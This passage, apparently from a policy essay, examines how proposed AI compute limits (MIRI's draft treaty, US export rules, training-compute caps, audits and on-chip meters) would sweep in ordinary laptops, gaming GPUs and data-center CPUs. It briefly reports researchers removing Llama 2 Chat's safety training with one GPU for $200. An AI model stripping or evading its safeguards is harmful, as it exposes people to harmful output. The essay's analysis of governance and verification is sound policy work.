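These machines wouldn't have to work on the same task. Under the treaty, chips count as networked if they are in the same place, if the links between machines total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if people have connected them to work together. One example it gives is three H100 servers in the same building. By that standard, an office building with 793 Copilot+ PCs qualifies. A warehouse with 793 boxed laptops might too, since the definition also covers "any set of AI chips".

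The drafters may not have meant to cover ordinary chips. A laptop's main chip isn't designed primarily for AI, even if it contains an NPU. Huawei also calls its data-center accelerators NPUs, and the treaty names Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a cluster of 384 of them, as an example of a covered cluster. The drafters may have had those accelerators in mind when they listed NPUs.

But deleting the word wouldn't exempt the office, because the part of the definition about networked clusters refers to "chips" in general and would still include PCs in one building. The treaty's examples also include "every supercomputer", so the treaty would cover machines that only forecast the weather.

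The drafters answer that the definition is unfinished, and a note in the text says that an annex would have to define AI chips more precisely. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the draft as a finished law, but it leaves the problem of separating AI chips from ordinary ones to whoever would write the annex.

### The November 2025 version

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a longer version of the draft with a commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. It keeps the draft's definitions of AI chips and covered clusters, but the commentary acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. The agreement therefore relies on total computing capacity, and would require monitoring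 of any group of chips that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents and could be configured to train or run AI.

An annex could remove laptops from the list of AI chips, but office PCs can run AI models, so they would still meet the test in the commentary. Read literally, the agreement would require the office's PCs to be in a facility that the government had declared to an international body. The government would have to register the chips' serial numbers, where available, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before a planned transfer, which might include an employee taking a laptop home.

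Scher and colleagues say the threshold should have little effect on hobbyists and consumers, who rarely own 16 H100s, and that nobody would cross it by accident with a few old game consoles. They also say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. The threshold works as they intend for individuals, since hardly anyone owns 38 top gaming GPUs.

The threshold is high for a household but fairly low for a business that uses GPUs for graphics. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, but 38 RTX 5090s at $2,500 each would cost $95,000. An animation studio or a university department could easily own that many.

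A minimum TPP for each chip would solve most of the problem. If chips below 4,800 did not count, the annex would exempt phones, ordinary laptops and the 64-core CPUs, however many a building held. But it would also exempt hundreds of RTX 5090 Ds, at 4,750 each, that someone had connected together. The Bureau faced the same difficulty when it decided that a limit of 4,800 was not enough. The annex could instead exempt slower chips that merely share a building and still count those connected to work together.

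The agreement also has a much broader rule for chips that it does not consider AI chips. Members would need permission to sell "advanced computer chips" to countries outside the agreement, and the draft defines these as chips made with 28-nanometer or newer technology. Apple used that technology for the iPhone 5s in 2013, so the rule would cover the main chip of practically every phone and PC sold today. Members could still trade non-AI chips freely with each other, but the agreement would directly restrict general-purpose computing for a country that refused to join.

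### Which tests age badly

A fixed TPP limit for each chip covers more ordinary products every year. Intel's laptop chips went from 120 TOPS with Lunar Lake in 2024 to 180 with Panther Lake in 2026, a 50% increase. Three more 50% increases would bring them to about 608 TOPS, or a TPP of 4,860. An ordinary laptop chip would then need an expedited license for export to China, even if its maker did not market it for data centers.

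Performance-density thresholds go out of date even faster because better manufacturing raises the density of every kind of chip. Lunar Lake has a TPP of 960 on roughly 190 square millimeters of silicon. Its density of about 5 is more than twice that of the 64-core Xeon and not far below 5.92, where the strictest controls on smaller data-center chips begin. Density was useful in 2023 for telling new data-center chips from old ones, but it is a poor way to tell AI chips from laptop chips because laptop chips often use the newest manufacturing technology.

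Limits on transistor counts have the same weakness. The Bureau seems to have anticipated this in its 2025 rule for factories, which raises the limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. But a timetable depends on a forecast of how fast chips will improve, and these increases are modest.

The data-center test does not become stricter as chips get faster, but its result depends on how a company markets its product. Nvidia uses the same silicon design in the RTX 5090, a gaming card, and the RTX Pro 6000, which it sells in a server version. The gaming card needs at most an expedited license, while the server version needs a full one. The test also becomes a poorer way to identify AI chips as more ordinary software moves to data centers, because a chip designed for data centers may have nothing to do with AI.

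High-bandwidth memory is currently a better sign of an AI chip. Nearly all leading data-center accelerators have it, while phones, laptops, gaming cards and most CPUs do not. The Bureau already tells factories to investigate designs that combine it with more than 50 billion transistors. Scher and colleagues also suggest using it, along with specialized matrix circuits, to recognize AI chips during production, though they describe this as a snapshot of current designs. Matrix circuits alone would no longer distinguish AI chips, since many phones and PCs have them. The memory test could fail too if high-bandwidth memory became cheap enough for laptops, or if companies designed AI accelerators without it. Intel has already sold some Xeon CPUs with high-bandwidth memory.

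A low limit on the total capacity in one building becomes outdated quickly as ordinary chips improve. Exceeding a limit of 16 H100-equivalents takes 177 Panther Lake laptops, but would take only 53 laptops with a TPP of 4,860 each. The November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million TPP is 47 times as high, so ordinary equipment will take much longer to reach it.

Better algorithms create pressure in the opposite direction. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same ability out of reach, regulators would have to lower the 16-chip limit at the same rate. After four years it would be:

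16 ÷ 3⁴ = about **0.2 H100-equivalents**, or a TPP of about 3,130

One of today's gaming laptops would exceed that. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on AI algorithms as well as hardware.

Ordinary chips are crossing the fixed limits without catching up with AI accelerators. In 2024, Lunar Lake had about 6% of an H100's TPP. In 2026, Panther Lake has about 1% of the TPP of Nvidia's Rubin GPU, whose TPP is roughly 140,000 at 8 bits. A limit set at, for example, a tenth of the fastest accelerator's TPP would catch only the H100 among the chips in the earlier table. The limit would rise as accelerators improved, so it would suit a government that wants to keep a rival a few years behind. It would suit a treaty to halt AI only if the treaty also stopped the fastest accelerators from improving.

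## Could restraint target scale or use instead of chip type?

Limits on scale would separate AI from ordinary computing better than limits on chip type do. A rule about very large training runs or data centers could exempt nearly all phones, PCs and office servers, even those with matrix units. Rules about use could also protect ordinary work inside a large data center, but someone would have to check what the machines are doing. Controls built into chips could do some of that checking, but they are years away. The main weakness of a scale limit is that better algorithms reduce the computing a dangerous model needs, so regulators might have to keep lowering the limit toward what ordinary equipment can do.

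### Governing only industrial-scale computing

Sastry and colleagues wanted to exempt small-scale and non-AI computing because frontier AI uses so few of the world's chips. They estimated that data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Their example of a well-aimed rule was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and data centers that could do more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that second limit is:

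10²⁰ ÷ 990 trillion = about **101,000 H100s**

Sastry and colleagues wrote that renting enough computing power for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million. But their calculation is for GPT-4, which took about a fifth as many operations. At the same prices, 10²⁶ operations would have cost about $520 million, which strengthens their point, since no household or university lab would reach that scale.

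President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) still counts the order as evidence that governments can run such a reporting system, although nobody tested whether companies would report honestly.

AI chips are also less distinct than when Sastry and colleagues called them a small and distinct subset of all chips, because many phones, PCs and server CPUs now have matrix units. They are still a small subset. Even if all of the roughly 20 million AI chips had shipped in 2025, they would equal less than 2% of the phones shipped that year. The largest AI data center had reached 300,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025, three times the order's limit. These changes weaken the case for exempting chips by type and strengthen the case for exempting small installations.

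Sastry and colleagues warned that consumer hardware and risky AI computing could become harder to separate. They noted that nothing fundamental prevents people from training a model on many linked gaming GPUs, although training across huge numbers of scattered machines was not technically feasible in 2024.

### Cluster size

A limit on cluster size measures how much computing capacity is in one place or network. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets it at 16 H100-equivalents, mainly to support separate limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work with 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed to 1,980 trillion operations a second, and that they reach half of their theoretical peak:

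- 16 × 1,980 trillion × 50% = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second
- 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = about 630,000 seconds, or **7.3 days**

The table compares this with one RTX 5090 gaming GPU under the same assumptions.

| Rule in the draft agreement | Operations | 16 H100s | One RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needs approval above | 10²² | 7.3 days | 9 months |
| Ban on further training of existing models above | 10²³ | 73 days | 7.6 years |
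| Ban on all training above | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 76 years |

A cluster just below the limit could therefore train a small model in a week, which Scher and colleagues think is probably acceptable, but would take impractically long to train a prohibited new model. The limit is a much weaker obstacle to prohibited further training of existing models, which would take 73 days.

A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find data centers with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They also wanted to spare hobbyists, few of whom own $500,000 worth of AI chips. Still, they say the limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. It would then take half as many office PCs or gaming cards to count as a cluster.

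MIRI's *Summary* says an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That range is about right for gaming PCs but too low for most other PCs. Intel's Panther Lake laptop chip has about one eleventh of an H100's rated capacity, and a 40-TOPS NPU has about one fiftieth. Individual owners are therefore further from the limit than MIRI suggests.

Merging causes problems when many ordinary chips share a building, as in the office full of Copilot+ PCs. A much higher limit, such as the 758 H100-equivalents in the US rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies, avoids most of these problems. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this limit applies to the total capacity of one data center or of several linked ones. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, officials expect the rule to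 produce only about a hundred more license applications a year. However, the rule has a narrower purpose than the agreement and does not currently cover data centers inside the United States.

### Total training computation

A training limit caps the number of operations used to train one model, whichever chips do them. It doesn't cover running a finished model, a database, a video game or a weather forecast. Merging hardware therefore causes little trouble for such a limit, since a CPU with a matrix unit is affected only if someone trains a model on it.

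Merging in use matters more, because phones and PCs now come with trained models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. For a phone-sized model with 3 billion weights and, say, 10 trillion tokens, that is:

6 × 3 billion × 10 trillion = **1.8 × 10²³ operations**

Under MIRI's draft, the company would have to report its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. GPT-OSS-120B, the best single local model in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five times the level at which the draft would ban training. People could keep running the copies they have, but nobody could train a new model on that scale without an exemption, which the draft allows for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

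The European Union's AI Act imposes extra safety duties, rather than a ban, above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and relies on companies to report their own figures. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical means of checking such figures. Scher and colleagues therefore combine their training limits with the cluster limit, so that anyone training on undeclared chips would make very slow progress.

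### What the chips are used for

A rule about use can treat two identical racks of servers differently if one trains new AI models and the other answers customers' questions. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such a rule for AI companies. Both work at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals on AI. Their system has four steps:

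1. The company logs every job on its GPUs, including who started it, how long it ran, and which model or data it used.
2. It converts the hours on different GPUs to a common unit and separates "capabilities" work, which helps make models more capable, from everything else.
3. It publishes the share of computing that went to each kind of work.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

Larsen and Dean give an invented example in which a company spends 64% of its computing on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. A cap on capabilities research would force the company to move some of that computing to customers or safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

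The hardest step is deciding what counts as capabilities work, and Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest counting doubtful cases as capabilities work and not worrying about activities that need little computing. Larsen and Dean argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had reason to mislead the auditor.

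This system would audit only AI companies, not hospitals or households. It measures computing in GPU-hours, so it apparently would not count the CPUs that test a model's programs during reinforcement learning. That may not matter much, since the model needs GPUs to write those programs, and a cap on GPU time would therefore reduce the testing too.

A cloud provider would be harder to audit because its customers run many kinds of work. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, network traffic and memory activity. That was in cooperative settings, and even there the error rate matters. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs a month, 100 of them train AI models, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds:

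- Training jobs it flags: 100 × 95% = 95
- Other jobs it flags by mistake: 9,900 × 5% = 495

Only 95 of the 590 flagged jobs, or 16%, would be AI training. Inspectors would spend most of their time on climate simulations and financial models, and might have to look at customers' private work to clear them. Power use alone is an even weaker sign, because other heavy computing also draws a lot of electricity for long periods. Checking only very large jobs would reduce false alarms, so a rule about use works better when combined with a limit on scale.

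### Data centers with both kinds of chip

Under MIRI's draft, governments would avoid housing AI chips in the same facilities as other computing hardware, except for hardware that supports the AI chips. Scher and colleagues think mixed sites could make it harder to verify what the chips are doing. They cite as precedent the START I arms treaty, which banned keeping long-range nuclear missiles at space-launch sites.

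They also concede that the separation isn't strictly necessary and may not be desirable. Companies often house the two kinds of chip together, and separating them might be more inconvenient than monitoring mixed sites. This seems right, particularly now that AI agents use so many ordinary CPUs. A CPU might support AI chips in the morning by compiling an agent's program, then run a shop's website in the afternoon. The draft doesn't define which hardware counts as supporting, and strict separation would force cloud providers to keep spare CPUs at two sites instead of sharing them.

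The draft would let large data centers stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors would check that the centers were used only for non-AI work or permitted AI work, such as running old models.

### Controls built into chips

A chip could also count its own operations and stop when it reached an authorized total. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, including several designs for such a meter. One design would spread 10,000 security circuits across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

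The problem is making the meter secure. H100s already have counters for operations and memory use, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and did not protect them against a determined owner. Ansari found no working prototypes of a secure meter. He cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough chips would have one. If work started at the beginning of 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Scher and colleagues think developing secure controls would take 2 to 5 years. They hope adding the controls to existing chips would then take only 1 to 2 years, provided governments were already tracking the chips.

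Only chips with a meter would be affected, so a government could require meters in data-center accelerators and exempt phones and PCs. But a count of operations would not distinguish training from scientific work, so a chemist who emulates 64-bit arithmetic on AI circuits could use up the allowance without training a neural network. The RTX 5090 also uses the same silicon as a server card, so a meter added for that card would be inside gaming PCs too, unless Nvidia disabled it there or made two designs.

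### A cloud provider, a university and a household

The table applies each option to three invented owners. The cloud provider's CPUs run websites and the tools that AI agents use. The university runs scientific simulations and trains some small models, and the household has a powerful gaming PC.

| | Cloud provider | University | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10,000 Xeons with 64 cores | 64 H100s | One RTX 5090 |
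| H100-equivalents | about 1,990 | 64 | 0.42 |
| Cluster limit of 16 | Covered | Covered | Spared |
| Training limits | Spared if it trains nothing | Approval needed above 10²² operations | Spared in practice |
| Audits of AI companies | Spared | Spared | Spared |
| Meters in data-center accelerators | Spared | Covered | Spared unless the chip design is shared |

The cloud provider has 124 times the computing power that the cluster limit allows, although neither its websites nor its agent tools train a model. Switching off the CPUs' matrix units would not solve this. The vector circuits alone give each CPU a TPP of about 390, so 650 CPUs would still exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Taken literally, the limit covers almost any large data center, even one with no AI hardware.

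Monitoring could show that such a site is harmless. Ansari mentions one useful signal, the share of a processor's instructions that are multiply-adds, which should be low for websites and compilers. That share wouldn't distinguish websites from agents' tools, but a regulator who cares about training wouldn't need to. A regulator who wanted to restrict the agents themselves would have to know which customer or program started each job.

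The university would bear a heavier burden. MIRI says 16 H100-equivalents is about the size of a well-funded university lab's cluster, so serious academic computing starts at about the limit. The university would have to declare its cluster even if it ran only simulations. It might also have to move the chips into a larger data center and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues don't consider very onerous because cloud customers already work that way.

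If the university trained models, it could reach 10²² operations in less than two days and would then need the inspectors' approval. Training a useful scientific model can take computation in that range. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations, according to Sastry and colleagues. The limits in the 2023 executive order would not have applied to this university.

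The household could own 37 such cards without exceeding the cluster limit, and it could train on one card nonstop for nine months before the training required approval.

### Better algorithms and the falling threshold

The margin for households depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. If that amount keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, training that would take an RTX 5090 76 years today would, four years from now, take:

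76 ÷ 3⁴ = 0.94 years, or about **11 months**

The card's 32 gigabytes of memory would still be an obstacle for many models, but the trend would give much smaller clusters the same ability. The trend is also an average, and progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Another such jump could suddenly leave regulators' limits too high, even if they were lowering them on a fixed schedule.

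Some risks already involve too little computing power for any practical limit on scale to catch. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, so that it answered most harmful requests. Sastry and colleagues accept that rules about computing hardware cannot reliably reach small models like this and that governments need other policies for them.

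Their reply to the broader objection is that the most capable models still need more computing each year. A company with a large cluster can use the better algorithms too, and will stay ahead as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. Ansari reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, and researchers have recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. A limit aimed at the leading developers can therefore rise further above what ordinary equipment can do.

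This reply is convincing if the aim is to slow the leading companies, but much weaker if a particular ability is dangerous no matter who has it. The best models that fit on a gaming GPU have trailed the frontier by a year or less on benchmarks, so regulating the largest clusters may only delay the spread of an ability, giving society time to prepare. A halt like the one MIRI proposes would stop the frontier from moving, but the computing needed to reach it would keep falling unless research on algorithms stopped too.

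That is why MIRI also wants to restrict research, which could again affect ordinary computing. Its list of restricted subjects includes more efficient AI chips and new ways of manufacturing them. The factories that make AI chips also make ordinary processors, often with the same technology. Scher and colleagues hope the research restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, but this would require a much narrower definition of restricted research on chip manufacturing.

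Limits on large clusters could also slow algorithmic progress, even without a general ban on research. Sastry and colleagues note that researchers need a lot of computing to test new ideas, and Larsen and Dean's cap would cover those experiments. Thresholds might then have to fall by less than a factor of three each year, though no one knows how much less.

### The 2026 proposals and consumer devices

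In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) quotes the letter's claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi gives a later count of 1,224 signatures and stresses that the signatories are asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

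More specific proposals have followed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of ability are developed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* divides many of the proposals into limits on development inputs, such as computing, and delays before release. Larsen and Dean's cap is of the first kind. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even limits on other inputs need audited records of computing, because a company could otherwise do prohibited work on unchecked machines.

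AI company leaders have mostly proposed limits on the models themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic CEO Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable but wants laws to slow it. He would rather block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching safety improvements than cap computing, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He would apply the law only to frontier companies. He also recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

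OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not specify an initial limit.

Rules like these apply whichever chips a company uses, so they would still work if AI and general-purpose hardware merged. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what models can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Regulators can estimate the amount of computing in advance, which makes it useful for deciding which training runs to watch.

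The proposals from Amodei and from Larsen and Dean are aimed at AI companies, so they would affect phones and PCs mainly through the models that run on them. MIRI's draft comes closer to regulating home hardware. According to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, governments would make a reasonable effort to monitor chip sales above 1 H100-equivalent, to notice anyone assembling a large cluster. The drafters considered registering every such chip and sale but left this out, partly because they expect few of these chips to be unaccounted for.

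One RTX 5090, at 0.42 H100-equivalents, would be below that level, but three bought at once would be above it. A future gaming card about 2.4 times as fast would exceed it by itself. Governments would then have to raise the level or start monitoring ordinary purchases by gamers.
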